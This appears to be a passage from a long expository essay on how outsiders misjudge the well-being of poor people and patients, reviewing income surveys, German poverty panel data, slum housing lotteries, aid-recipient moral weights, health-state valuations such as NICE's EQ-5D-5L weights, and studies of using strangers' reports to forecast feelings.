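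Low earners were less happy in other American data. In a 2004 national survey cited by Kahneman and colleagues, 17% of people with family incomes under $20,000 called themselves "not too happy", compared with 5% of those with incomes of at least $90,000. Outsiders correctly judged that low earners were less happy but misjudged the size of the difference.

How wrong outsiders are about the effect of income on happiness may depend on the measure. Among 745 women in Columbus, Ohio, household income correlated .32 with life satisfaction but only .06 with average happiness over the episodes of the previous day. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that asking people about life as a whole makes them think about how their income compares with others', which would be a focusing illusion in people's judgments of their own lives. Alternatively, a woman with large debts may be right to count them when she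 judges her life, even if she didn't think about them at times during the previous day.

*From wealth to well-being?* (Aknin, Norton and Dunn, 2009) provides a useful second test because its surveys asked about life as a whole and covered the full range of incomes. In the first survey, 429 Americans rated their own lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible), then predicted the rating of someone at each of ten household incomes, presented one at a time.

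People predicted life ratings fairly accurately for household incomes of $90,000 or more. For incomes of $55,000 or less, they predicted far lower ratings than people with those incomes gave their own lives. They also expected small differences between low incomes, such as $25,000 and $35,000, to matter much more than they did. The actual correlation between income and life ratings was .25.

These respondents might simply have had a bleak stereotype of poor people, so Aknin and colleagues ran a second survey, asking 315 Americans to predict their own satisfaction at each income as well as someone else's. The participants were almost as pessimistic about themselves, predicting an average of 52.2 out of 100 across all incomes, compared with 49.6 for another person.

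The evidence is weakest for the poorest people. Only 64 people in the first survey and 22 in the second had household incomes below $15,000, and some may have been students or retired people with savings. Aknin and colleagues point out that people in the two lowest income groups were in their mid-thirties on average, with about the usual spread of ages. That makes it unlikely that most were students or pensioners, but it doesn't show how many had savings or family to fall back on.

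Having a low income also differs from losing a high one. Someone with a large mortgage who imagines living on $25,000 may picture losing her house, but a person who has always had that income probably never bought one. The homeowner's forecast could be a reasonable guess about the first year after a loss of income but a poor description of how most people on $25,000 live. Panel data can show what happens to people who become poor.

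### Germans who become poor

In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016) used data on almost 54,000 people from the German panel from 1985 to 2012. They counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. They then compared each person's life satisfaction when poor and when not poor, on a scale from 0 to 10.

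Depth mattered. Having an income just below the poverty line lowered satisfaction by 0.138 points. An income of half the poverty line lowered it by about 0.35:

0.138 + 0.5 × 0.429 ≈ 0.35

To look for adaptation, Clark and colleagues followed 8,115 spells of poverty from the start and estimated the loss of satisfaction at each length.

| Time since becoming poor | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
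| Under 1 year | −0.225 | −0.142 | −0.291 |
| 1–2 years | −0.247 | −0.277 | −0.227 |
| 2–3 years | −0.218 | −0.172 | −0.252 |
| 3–4 years | −0.247 | −0.283 | −0.216 |
| 4–5 years | −0.271 | −0.208 | −0.305 |
| Over 5 years | −0.207 | −0.313 | −0.128 |

The loss is about as large after five years as in the first year. In the adaptation model, the constant c, the part that doesn't fade with time, accounts for nearly all of it. Women recovered somewhat after five years, but the recovery came from those who were at least 60 when they became poor, some of whom may have been recovering from the death of a husband.

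A flat average could be misleading if resilient people escaped poverty early while the unhappiest stayed poor. Clark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only spells of more than two, three or four years, and each time the loss stayed roughly constant. Unemployment doesn't explain the result either, since fewer than a tenth of the spells began with it. People in those spells recovered more than others, probably because many found work that still left them poor.

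Galiani and colleagues object that something the survey didn't measure, such as a change in a person's productivity or effort, could cause both poverty and dissatisfaction. For example, a man who becomes depressed may work fewer hours and enjoy life less. Comparing him with his earlier self doesn't rule this out, because he wasn't depressed then.

A loss of 0.2 or 0.3 points is small on an eleven-point scale, but it is the effect of low income alone, because Clark and colleagues held employment and marital status constant. Unemployment lowered satisfaction by a further 0.68 points, and separation from a spouse by 0.37. An outsider who imagines poverty may also be imagining unemployment or separation. If so, some of the apparent exaggeration is a disagreement about what "being poor" includes.

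The study also leaves out anyone who was already poor when they joined the panel, since it was unclear how long they had been poor. It therefore can't test the economist Amartya Sen's suggestion that people deprived for a very long time learn to be content with little. Poor households in Germany also usually have running water and a solid roof, so the findings may not apply to more severe poverty.

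### Better houses in Latin American slums

Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, studied an improvement in the circumstances of much poorer people. TECHO, a Latin American charity, builds simple houses for families in slums in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, many of whom live in homes with dirt floors and walls of cardboard, tin or plastic. A TECHO house has 18 square metres of raised floor, proper walls and a tin roof, but no kitchen, bathroom or plumbing. It costs less than $1,000, of which the family pays a tenth. In El Salvador, that tenth equalled more than three months' earnings per person.

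TECHO couldn't afford a house for everyone, so it held a lottery among eligible families in 74 settlements. Comparing winners with losers therefore gives much stronger evidence of the houses' effects than comparing people who live in good and bad houses. The charity built in two phases, so when interviewers returned, families in some settlements had been in their houses for about 16 months on average, and those in others for about 24.

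Galiani and colleagues measured the share of people who were satisfied or very satisfied with their quality of life. Before the houses were built, the share was 27% in both groups of settlements. After 16 months, it was about 26 percentage points higher among families offered a house than among those who lost the lottery. After 24 months, the difference was about 10 points, roughly 60% less. Families' satisfaction with their floors, walls and roofs also declined, although the houses had not measurably deteriorated.

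These figures leave out many people in the comparison group in El Salvador, whose answers to this question were missing because of a data collection problem. In their main analysis, Galiani and colleagues counted 84 of the missing answers as "satisfied", and about the same proportion of the gain disappeared.

The lottery determined which families got a house but not which settlements came first. The 60% decline is a difference between families in different settlements, because researchers did not interview any family at both 16 and 24 months. The two groups of settlements were similar beforehand, so the comparison is reasonable, but differences in local conditions could still explain part of the decline. When each country is considered separately, the decline is statistically reliable only in Mexico, where the two groups' time in their houses differed by just five months.

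Interviewers also asked about floors, walls, roofs and rain just before they asked about life in general. As with the students who were asked about dating first, this may have led people to give their houses more weight in judging their lives than they would on an ordinary day. The question order can't by itself create a difference between winners and losers, because it was the same for every family.

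Galiani and colleagues used a model of adaptation to forecast that the whole gain would be gone after 28 months. Two points in time are not enough to establish this. If the gain shrank by the same amount every month, it would reach zero after about 29 months, but if it shrank by the same proportion every month, a quarter of the gain measured at 16 months would remain at 28. The study measured partial adaptation, and its forecast of complete adaptation is much less certain.

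### Why a loss might last longer than a gain

The German and Latin American results conflict less than they appear to. The families who received houses got used to them but remained very poor, because their incomes and assets stayed about the same. The Germans in the study also remained poor, and their dissatisfaction lasted as long as their poverty.

Attention could explain this difference. A family has less and less reason to think about a roof that keeps the rain out, but they have to think about a shortage of money whenever the rent is due or a child needs shoes. If adaptation depends largely on attention, people should adapt faster to a dry house than to a shortage of money.

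Rising standards could also explain why people became less satisfied with walls that hadn't changed. After a year with a dry floor, a family may start to want a kitchen. This would be a form of scale recalibration, and the families might have been just as comfortable at 24 months as at 16. In Germany, recalibration should have led poor people to accept less and report more satisfaction, but their reported satisfaction didn't rise.

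Alternatively, people may get used to gains more readily than to losses. Clark and colleagues found that after any fall in income, people did not clearly adapt until their income recovered, though a fall into poverty was about twice as bad as other falls. An earlier analysis of the same German panel, which they cite, found that people adapted completely within four years to income changes of all kinds. Those changes included many rises, so the two results would be consistent if people adapt mainly to rises. This remains a guess, because nobody in either the German or the Latin American study experienced both a gain and a comparable loss.

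Concern for relative position explains the results less well. Galiani and colleagues found that the poorest families, whose wealth grew most in proportion, kept no more of the gain in well-being than other families did. They should have kept more if people in the slums cared only about their position relative to their neighbours. Timing is also an unlikely explanation. Clark and colleagues could have missed adaptation in the first few months of poverty, but they should have seen the effect of poverty weaken between the second and third years if poor Germans adapted as quickly as the Latin American families.

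An outsider can overestimate the size of a loss and still underestimate how long it lasts. In the American surveys, people overestimated how much poverty lowers mood and satisfaction. An outsider who had read about dialysis patients and concluded that poor people soon get used to poverty would underestimate how long the effect lasts. If he predicted a loss of 1 point that faded to nothing in two years, when the true loss was 0.25 points every year, he would overestimate the harm of a short spell of poverty and underestimate the harm of a very long one. The German study didn't collect outsiders' forecasts, so it can't show how often people underestimate the duration.

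### What donors think homeless people need

Outsiders can also misjudge which parts of poverty matter most to the people living in it. Schroeder and Epley (2020), in *Demeaning*, compared how people rate their own needs with how others rate those needs. The Happier Lives Institute reports that charity donors predicted homeless people would rate physical needs, such as food, at 8.84 on a scale from 1 to 10, and psychological needs, such as meaning and purpose, at 6.81. Homeless people rated both at about 8.5.

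The donors were nearly right about food. Almost all of their error was about psychological needs, which they underestimated by about 1.7 points. A donor who thinks this way might fund a shelter that serves good meals but treats its residents like children.

Schroeder and Epley regard the error as a form of dehumanization, in which people minimize the importance of others' psychological needs. The Happier Lives Institute puts more weight on the fact that inner states are harder to imagine than hunger or cold. Describing loneliness or a lack of purpose to donors might reduce the error if they can't easily picture these states, but it might not if they think homeless people have simpler minds than their own.

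The homeless people's ratings don't show that they would give up meals for a greater sense of purpose, because a person can rate every need 8 or 9. To learn how people value one need against another, a researcher has to ask them to choose between them.

### Asking aid recipients to make the trade-offs

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that give people money. It uses "moral weights", numbers for the relative value of different outcomes. At first, these came largely from its own staff, who were outsiders to the lives of most of the people the charities serve. GiveWell explains in *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) that very few researchers had asked people in low-income countries how they would make such trade-offs, so it paid the research organisation IDinsight to ask them.

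IDinsight surveyed 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya in 2018 and 2019, according to its *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*. Some questions measured what economists call the value of a statistical life. If people who live on $300 a year would each give up $3 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, a thousand of them would together give up $3,000 to prevent one expected death. Doubling one person's consumption for a year costs $300, so preventing a death is worth ten such doublings to them. GiveWell wanted a ratio of this kind, along with the value of preventing deaths at different ages.

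*Using people's preferences and values to inform funding decisions* (Stein and Li, 2021) reports two differences from what GiveWell had assumed. Respondents placed more value on saving lives relative to cash, and more value on saving young children relative to older children and adults. GiveWell used the results to update its 2019 model. Other things being equal, the change makes programmes that prevent young children's deaths look better relative to cash transfers.

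IDinsight's *Save a life or give cash* also reports that respondents valued saving lives more than extrapolations from similar data elsewhere had predicted. An adviser who assumed that very poor people care mainly about getting more money would therefore have misjudged this group, much as the donors misjudged homeless people. But the survey measured decision utility, not how respondents felt from day to day, so it can't show whether GiveWell's staff had overestimated the respondents' unhappiness.

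The respondents knew what it was like to live on very little, but many had probably never had a year in which their consumption doubled. They could misjudge how more money would affect them, as the dialysis patients misjudged life without kidney disease. Questions about small risks of death are also hard for anyone to answer, and some people may refuse on principle to set a price on a child's life.

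GiveWell treats the answers as provisional. In a document comparing ways to set moral weights, it wrote that it did not believe the results were a "true, credible set of preferences". In its 2025 plan for further work with IDinsight, GiveWell says its current weights are still partly based on the survey. It proposes reviewing newer research and testing newer methods before deciding whether to pay for another survey. It also wants to find out whether people can be asked to value states of illness and access to contraception.

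## How patients value, rate and remember their own health

A patient can rate her life highly and still want very much to be well. Health economists measure the strength of that wish with the time trade-off. An interviewer asks her to choose between ten years in her present condition and some shorter time in full health, then varies the shorter time until she has no preference. Suppose that happens at x years. If a year in full health counts as 1, then:

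10 × value of the condition = x

If a person finds x healthy years as good as ten years with a condition, the condition's value is x/10. For example, a woman who finds eight healthy years as good as ten years with severe arthritis values life with severe arthritis at .80.

Loewenstein and Ubel give an example from their own research on colostomies. Patients imagined that they had 120 months left to live and said how many of them they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months:

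(120 − 18) ÷ 120 = .85

These colostomy patients' moods were similar to those of people without colostomies, yet the typical patient would have given up a year and a half of life to be rid of hers. Loewenstein and Ubel also cite research by Torrance (1976) in which many dialysis patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years for normal kidneys. The dialysis patients' average of .56 in Sackett and Torrance's survey corresponds to giving up 4.4 years out of ten. By this measure, needing dialysis is one of the worst things that can happen to someone, even though it barely affected the moods Riis and colleagues recorded.

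The answers also depend on how a patient feels about the future and about death. The years she gives up come at the end of her life, so if she cares little about the distant future, she will give up more of them for the same improvement in health. A patient who is terrified of dying may refuse to give up even a week, however ill she feels.

### Why contented patients would give up years

Loewenstein and Ubel think these patients care about things that measures of mood leave out, such as the range of activities open to them. A dialysis patient may be cheerful most of the day and still resent that she can't take a long trip.

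Patients may also overestimate how much happier they would be without the disease, as those in the dialysis study did. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a patient cares only about her mood, and thinks that a life spent in a neutral mood is no better than being dead. The value of life on dialysis is then her mood on dialysis divided by her mood without kidney disease:

Using patients' own estimates: 0.61 ÷ 1.16 = .53

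Using the moods people recorded: 0.70 ÷ 0.83 = .84

The first figure is close to the .56 from the 1970s. The assumption about neutral moods is crude, and the two figures come from different patients nearly three decades apart, so the match may be a coincidence. But someone who cared only about her mood could make a very large sacrifice just because she misjudged what she would gain.

An experiment that Loewenstein and Ubel describe suggests that expected misery doesn't fully explain why people want to avoid disability. An adaptation exercise had raised people's ratings of life with a disability, and Damschroder and her co-authors tested whether it also changed how much life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a condition. It had no significant effect on either answer for any of the four conditions tested (paraplegia, colostomy, amputation below the knee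 and chronic pain). If people wanted to avoid disability mainly because they expected to be miserable, the exercise should have made them less willing to give up years of life.

The participants were imagining these conditions, though, so the experiment can't show what drives the choices of people who have them. Its result also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that thinking about adaptation raised the value people placed on saving others with paraplegia. People may be more ready to take adaptation into account when judging other people's lives than when judging their own.

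### How the gap changes with the question

Researchers who compare patients' valuations with other people's mostly use the time trade-off, the standard gamble or the visual analogue scale. In the standard gamble, people state the highest risk of death they would accept for a cure. Someone whose limit is 10% values her condition at .90. The visual analogue scale is simpler, because people only mark a point on a line between the worst and best states.

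Two meta-analyses of these comparisons reached different conclusions. *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences* (Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues, 2006) combined 78 estimates from 33 articles. Patients' average valuations differed from the public's by no more than about .01, whether patients valued their own health or a hypothetical state.

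In *Mind the gap*, Peeters (2011) reports a later meta-analysis with Anne Stiggelbout that did find a gap. Across 30 studies, patients' values were a fifth of a standard deviation higher than other people's, usually considered a small difference. The table gives the results in points on the scale where 0 is dead and 1 is full health.

| | Comparisons | Patients' value minus other people's |
|---|---|---|
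| Time trade-off | 25 | .05 |
| Visual analogue scale | 22 | .04 |
| Standard gamble | 24 | .01 |
| Time trade-off, patients valuing their own health | 3 | .24 |
| Time trade-off, both groups valuing a description | 22 | .02 |

Over ten years of illness, a difference of .05 amounts to 0.5 quality-adjusted life years, and a difference of .24 amounts to 2.4. The average gap was small because patients in most comparisons valued a written description. When patients valued their own health, the gap was twelve times as large. The pooled result in *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* showed the same pattern.

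However, the .24 is based on only three comparisons, and the differences between types of study were no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Peeters declines to draw practical conclusions from these differences. They also conflict with Dolders and colleagues' finding of no gap even when patients valued their own health.

Peeters suggests that ten newer studies may explain part of the disagreement, and that Dolders and colleagues may have made errors by counting several estimates from the same people. The second explanation is only partly convincing, because counting the same people repeatedly makes a result look more precise than it is, which should make a gap easier to find. Repeated counting could hide a gap only by giving too much weight to studies that happened to find none.

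The standard gamble may show no gap between patients and healthy people because it is not sensitive enough to detect one. Most people hate to risk death, so they accept only tiny risks and give nearly every condition a value close to 1. The two groups could then think very differently about a condition and still give almost the same answer.

Peeters also suggests that patients' valuations of their own health would be biased by loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining something equally good. In a time trade-off, a patient must give up years she already has to gain health she lacks. Loss aversion would make her reluctant to trade and so raise the value she gives her condition, even if she thought no better of it than a healthy person does. Some of the .24 would then come from patients' own bias.

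The disease also matters. *A Systematic Literature Review of Health Utility Values in Breast Cancer* (2022) found that patients gave higher values than the public. In *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* (2025), thyroid cancer survivors also valued life with such a cancer more highly than the general population did. But that paper cites a study in which the public gave higher values than patients with breast or bowel cancer when both groups valued the same general descriptions of health. Perhaps the public fears the word "cancer" more than the tiredness and pain listed in a general description.

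Outsiders who know patients may also judge differently from those who don't. On the visual analogue scale, members of the public gave values .07 lower than patients did, while values from professionals and patients' relatives did not reliably differ from patients' own. Peeters attributes this to the professionals' and relatives' experience with patients. The emergency staff who were pessimistic about spinal cord injury also had experience with patients, but mostly in the first few hours after the injury.

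### Testing for scale recalibration

Patients' higher ratings could also reflect a change in how they use the scale, known as scale recalibration. A man with lung disease who used to rate a day without hill-walking at 50 might now rate a day without needing an ambulance at 70, while feeling no better than an outsider expects.

In an experiment by Ubel and others, older people rated their own health more highly when the top of the scale was "perfect health for someone your age" than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the top was labeled only "perfect health", they seemed to use their own age group as the standard. An 85-year-old and a 20-year-old who both give their health a rating of 80 may therefore be in very different health.

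Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are They Really That Happy?*, looked for a way to distinguish a change in how people use a rating scale from a change in how they view the disease. Their participants, recruited from an internet panel, were 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Everyone rated the quality of life of people in 23 situations, from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). The situations included dandruff, a long commute, a bad marriage, paraplegia and the death of a child. Participants then rated short descriptions of lung disease and diabetes on the same scale. Finally, they saw all 25 situations ranked by their ratings and could change any rating they disagreed with.

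If patients simply use higher numbers, they should also rate the commute and the bad marriage more highly, and their own disease should keep its rank. If they see their disease differently, it should move up the ranking while the other items stay where they are.

The second pattern appeared. Having a chronic illness changed people's view of that illness but not of illness in general. Both groups of patients ranked and rated their own disease higher than healthy people did. But people with diabetes rated lung disease at 54.8, against 54.4 from healthy people, and people with lung disease rated diabetes at 65.1, against 63.6 from healthy people. Across all the situations, the three groups did not reliably differ in their average, highest or lowest ratings, or in the gap between highest and lowest.

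On this evidence, a general shift in the scale explains none of the gap. But patients might apply a different standard only to their own disease. A woman with diabetes could rate diabetes by the standard of "good, for a diabetic" and migraine by the ordinary standard. Diabetes would then move up her list even though she thought no better of it. Showing her the whole list makes this less likely, because she would see that she had ranked diabetes above problems she considers milder, but it remains possible.

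The difference in ratings of lung disease was also small. Judging from the reported test statistics, patients rated it about 3 points higher than healthy people did, versus about 10 points for diabetes. The lung result was statistically significant at the usual threshold only because Lacey and colleagues had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test.

Participants also rated their own lives on the same scale. The most informative ratings come from the 115 people with lung disease and the 80 with diabetes who said their condition was about the same as the one described.

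| Quality of life (0 to 100) | Lung disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people rating the description | 54.4 | 63.6 |
| Patients like those described, rating their own lives | 72.3 | 75.9 |
| Healthy people rating their own lives | 82.7 | 82.7 |

Healthy people were right that these diseases reduce quality of life, but they overestimated how much. They rated life with lung disease 28 points below their own lives, while the patients in the table scored only about 10 points below healthy people. For diabetes, the gaps were 19 and 7 points.

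Patients with lung disease rated their own lives about 18 points higher than healthy people rated a description of the disease. When patients rated the same description, their ratings were only about 3 points higher than healthy people's. Most of the 18 points therefore seem to come from the difference between rating a life and rating a disease. A man who rates his own life can consider his marriage and his garden, but when he reads about getting out of breath on the stairs, he thinks about his lungs. The focusing illusion may affect him almost as much as it affects an outsider. For diabetes, most of the gap remained when patients rated the description, so living with that disease seems to have changed how they saw it.

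Lacey and colleagues also distinguish scale recalibration from a real change in values. Someone who can no longer play tennis may come to care less about sport and more about religion. Her ratings rise because her life now contains more of what she wants, so it would be odd to correct them as if she had misread the scale. Research on "response shift", a term for any change in the meaning of a person's answers about her health, often groups the two together.

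Patients might also claim to be happier than they are when they know that an interviewer is interested in their illness. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a telephone survey that tested this in people with Parkinson's disease. Interviewers told half of them that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and the other half that it came from university researchers surveying people in the area. Satisfaction with life was more closely related to satisfaction with health in the group told about the clinic, which shows that mentioning it made people think more about their illness. But the two groups were equally satisfied with their lives on average. This is good evidence that patients don't exaggerate their happiness for the benefit of their clinic, though the survey couldn't detect people who exaggerate it to everyone.

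### Former patients

Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 people who had had colostomies, 100 of whom had since regained normal bowel function, and 567 members of the public. In time trade-offs, the former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did. Their values were similar to the public's, even though they had lived with a colostomy themselves.

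Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients, when asked what life with a colostomy had been like, may have inferred what it must have been like instead of remembering it. People often reconstruct the past this way. If the former patients shared the public's assumption that a colostomy makes life miserable, that would explain why their answers were so close to the public's.

But the former patients may have remembered correctly. Reversible colostomies are often temporary, so many of these people may have known only the first, hardest months. In *Happily Hopeless*, only patients with permanent ostomies became more satisfied over time. Current and former patients may therefore have accurately described different experiences. Those who hated their colostomies most also had the strongest reason to accept another operation, which would lower the former patients' average further.

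Loss aversion could lead current and former patients to value a condition differently even if they agreed about everything else, because each group would favour the state it is in now. Current patients have to give up years of life to gain something they lack, whereas former patients imagine losing something they have regained.

Former patients have to remember life with the condition, while current patients have to imagine life without it. So if current patients value life with a colostomy at .85 and former patients value it at much less, the true value could be near either figure or between them.

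### Before and after a kidney transplant

Researchers can reduce the problem by questioning the same people before and after their health changes. Smith, Jepson and colleagues (2008), in *Mispredicting and misremembering*, did this with kidney transplant patients. The patients' quality of life improved after the transplant, but by less than they had expected. They also remembered their life before the transplant as worse than they had rated it at the time.

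An invented example shows how these errors fit together. Suppose a patient's ratings out of 100 are as follows:

| | Rating |
|---|---|
| Life on dialysis, rated before the transplant | 60 |
| Life after the transplant, as she predicts it | 85 |
| Life after the transplant, when it comes | 75 |
| Life on dialysis, as she remembers it afterwards | 50 |

She expected a gain of 25 points and got 15. But she now remembers dialysis as a 50, so she thinks she gained the 25 points she predicted and doesn't notice that her forecast was wrong. If a friend on dialysis asks her whether a transplant is worth it, she will pass on the exaggerated figure with the authority of someone who has been through it.

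Scale recalibration could produce the same four numbers without any mistake by the patient. Suppose good health has raised her standards, so that she now rates any life 10 points lower than she used to. Her new life, which she rates 75, would have been an 85 on her old scale, as she predicted. Her old life, which she rated 60 at the time, really is a 50 on her new scale. The true gain would be 25 points, and a researcher who subtracted 60 from 75 would underestimate it by 10.

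The test by Lacey and colleagues makes a change of scale less plausible, since illness did not seem to change how people used the scale in general. But they compared different people at one time, and a sudden recovery might change someone's standards more than years of stable illness. Asking transplant patients to rate a long commute and paraplegia before and after the operation would help to settle the question, because a general change of scale would lower those ratings too.

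If the errors are real, they cast doubt on only some of what patients report. The dialysis patients in the study by Riis and colleagues accurately recalled their moods over the past week, and there is no evidence in the transplant study that patients were wrong about how they felt at the time. The apparent errors concerned a life they had not yet led or no longer led. Trading years on dialysis against years in full health requires patients to judge both lives, so it is more prone to these errors than reporting today's mood. The third premise of the vindication argument, that insiders make no comparable errors about their own condition, is therefore easier to defend for how a condition feels than for how much it is worth giving up to escape it.

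Outsiders' trade-offs also have a weakness. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2008) argued in a lecture that researchers "are measuring fear" when they ask sighted people how much they would give up to avoid blindness. Those people are imagining becoming blind, which is a terrible thought.

### Whose valuations health agencies use

Health agencies have to choose a set of values even though the research is unsettled. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments are good value for the health service in England, relies on patients to describe their health and on outsiders to value it. Under the rules in its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), patients fill in a questionnaire, the EQ-5D, about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula then turns their answers into a single value,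 using weights based on the choices of a representative sample of the UK public.

Under this system, if a patient can't walk, the formula subtracts the loss in quality of life that the public assigns to being unable to walk. She doesn't rate her own life, so her adaptation counts only if it changes one of her answers about her health, for example by making her less anxious.

The weights NICE had been using came from interviews in the early 1990s. A new set, which NICE (2025) said was based on the preferences of 1,200 people, became available in 2026. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set. Lamb wrote the article for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, whose members sell many of the medicines affected.

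NICE had commissioned an analysis of what the new weights would have done to 39 of its past decisions:

| Type of medicine | Median change in cost per quality-adjusted life year |
|---|---|
| Cancer medicines | −12% |
| Other medicines that extend life | −9% |
| Other medicines that do not extend life | +59% |

The last group included treatments for migraine, eczema and ulcerative colitis. If a medicine's cost per quality-adjusted life year rises by 59% under the new weights, the same money buys about 37% less measured benefit. For other life-extending medicines, the cost fell in 7 of 11 cases. NICE acknowledges that the change could harm people with some chronic and disabling conditions, because their treatments may look less cost-effective.

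*Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the research organisation the Office of Health Economics, explains the pattern. The new weights give values that are higher on average and span a narrower range. A year of life with an illness therefore counts for more, which favours medicines that extend life. Relieving the illness raises a patient's health value by less, which counts against medicines that improve quality of life without extending it. Adopting patients' higher values for dialysis would have the same two effects, but the old and new weights both came from the public. Some of the change may reflect better methods and a different population rather than a change in what people care about.

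According to *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden*, the Swedish agency that assesses treatments prefers valuations of a health condition by people who have it over average valuations by people imagining it. The agency holds that people with the condition know it best and that valuations should reflect adaptation. The EuroQol Group, which develops the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire, supports using the public's valuations because taxpayers pay for health care.

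The choice of weights matters most for severe illness. The old UK weights give the worst state on the questionnaire a value of −.59, meaning that the public considered it worse than being dead. The Swedish value for the same state is .34, according to *Predictive ability of the American Society of Anaesthesiologists physical status classification system*, which compares several countries' weights. It comes from a survey of more than 45,000 people and was calculated using the time trade-off. Keeping someone alive in that state for ten years would count as a loss of 5.9 quality-adjusted life years with the UK weights and a gain of 3.4 with the Swedish ones. Restoring that person to the best state would add 1.59 per year with the UK weights and .63 with the Swedish ones, which give the best state a value of .97.

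Adaptation probably explains only part of this difference. People who are bedridden, in extreme pain and extremely anxious seldom answer population surveys, so the Swedish figure for the worst state must depend heavily on a statistical model fitted to answers from people with milder problems. The few who do answer may also be coping unusually well. The British figure is also weak, because most of the people whose answers it is based on had never experienced anything like that state.

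*A utility valuation study assessing the impact of postprandial glucose control* used members of the public in the UK and people with diabetes in Sweden, because the two countries' agencies had different requirements. Companies that want to sell a treatment in both countries may have to ask both patients and the public.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost per quality-adjusted life year as a threshold for deciding what to cover. The law is aimed at measures that value a life less because of a person's disability. Using patients' own valuations would reduce that problem but not remove it. The colostomy patients valued their own health at .85, so a treatment that gave one of them ten more years would still count for less than one that gave ten more years to someone in full health.

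## Other people's reports and language models as sources of prediction

An outsider who wants to know what a condition is like can ask someone who has it instead of trying to imagine it. Psychologists call this surrogation, because the insider stands in for the person the outsider may become. A dialysis patient's rating of her week reflects the hours away from the machine and whatever coping she has done, so an outsider who uses that rating doesn't have to foresee either.

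### A stranger's rating against one's own imagination

In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) tested surrogation with speed dates. Female students predicted, on a scale from 1 to 100, how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with one of eight men. Some had seen the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his age, height and favourite book. Others had seen only the rating that another woman gave her own date with him. All the women then saw the information they had missed, so both groups knew the same things when they met him. After the date, they rated how much they had enjoyed it on the same scale.

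According to Time's *Quotes of the Day* (2009), the women who had only a stranger's rating made 49% smaller errors. But most of the women did not trust the method. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that 75% thought the profile would have better predicted the date they had just had, and 84% thought so about a future date with a different man.

In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story, which another student would supposedly use to sort them into one of three personality types. Half read descriptions of all three types and predicted how they would feel about each result. The others made their prediction after reading only how one earlier student had felt about being placed in the least flattering type. The researchers then told everyone that they belonged to that type. Students who had read the earlier student's reaction made errors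 63% smaller than those who had read the descriptions. When the researchers described the experiment to 63 other students, most expected the descriptions to be the better guide.

Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) says that asking a stranger makes people 30 to 60 percent "more likely to accurately predict" their own experience. The experiments measured the average distance between people's forecasts and their later ratings, not the likelihood of an accurate forecast. For example, if the women given the profile were off by 20 points on average, those given a stranger's rating would have been off by about 10.

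The speed-dating sample was very small. The count is 25 women in the paper's abstract and 33 in press reports, probably because the first woman to meet each of the eight men only supplied a rating. A sample of 25 leaves about a dozen women for each kind of information. The stranger's rating was also compared with a photograph and a list of favourites, which are a poor guide to whether five minutes of conversation will be fun. A doctor's description of dialysis would contain more relevant information.

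An earlier experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson (2006), described in Walsh and Ayton's *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (2009), suggests why the method works. One group received a prize, did a tedious task and reported how they felt. A second group, who knew they would also get the prize and do the task, predicted their own feelings. Some of them knew what the prize was, and they predicted badly, apparently because they pictured the prize and forgot about the boredom. Others knew only how a member of the first group had felt, and they predicted accurately.

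A grant report to the National Science Foundation on later research by Gilbert and his co-authors states that friends' and strangers' reports were equally useful, although people think a friend's is more useful. The researchers had expected friends and neighbours to be especially good guides, because people tend to live among others who share their tastes. The grant report adds that Koreans also made too little use of other people's reports. If strangers are as good as friends, a newly diagnosed patient who knows nobody with her disease loses little by asking a stranger who has it.

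### How much people differ

Surrogation assumes that the insider and the outsider would react similarly. Gilbert and his co-authors argue that they usually would, since nearly everyone prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies. But people who agree that something is unpleasant can still differ a good deal in how much it bothers them.

Some simple statistics show when this matters. Let s be the standard deviation of insiders' feelings, which measures how widely they are spread around their average. Let b be the amount by which an outsider's imagination misjudges that average. If she has no idea how she would differ from the average insider, the typical size of her error is:

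Using one insider's report: √2 × s, or about 1.4s

Using the average of many insiders' reports: s

Using her imagination: √(b² + s²)

The average of many reports is never worse than imagination. A single report is better than imagination only if outsiders' error about the average (b) is larger than the typical difference between an insider and that average (s).

For dialysis, one patient's report should predict another patient's mood better than a healthy person's imagination does. In the study by Riis and colleagues, healthy people misjudged patients' average mood by 1.08 points, and the reported statistics suggest that the standard deviation of patients' moods (s) was about 0.5. A prediction based on one patient's report would then typically be off by about 0.7 points, compared with about 1.2 points for one based on a healthy person's imagination.

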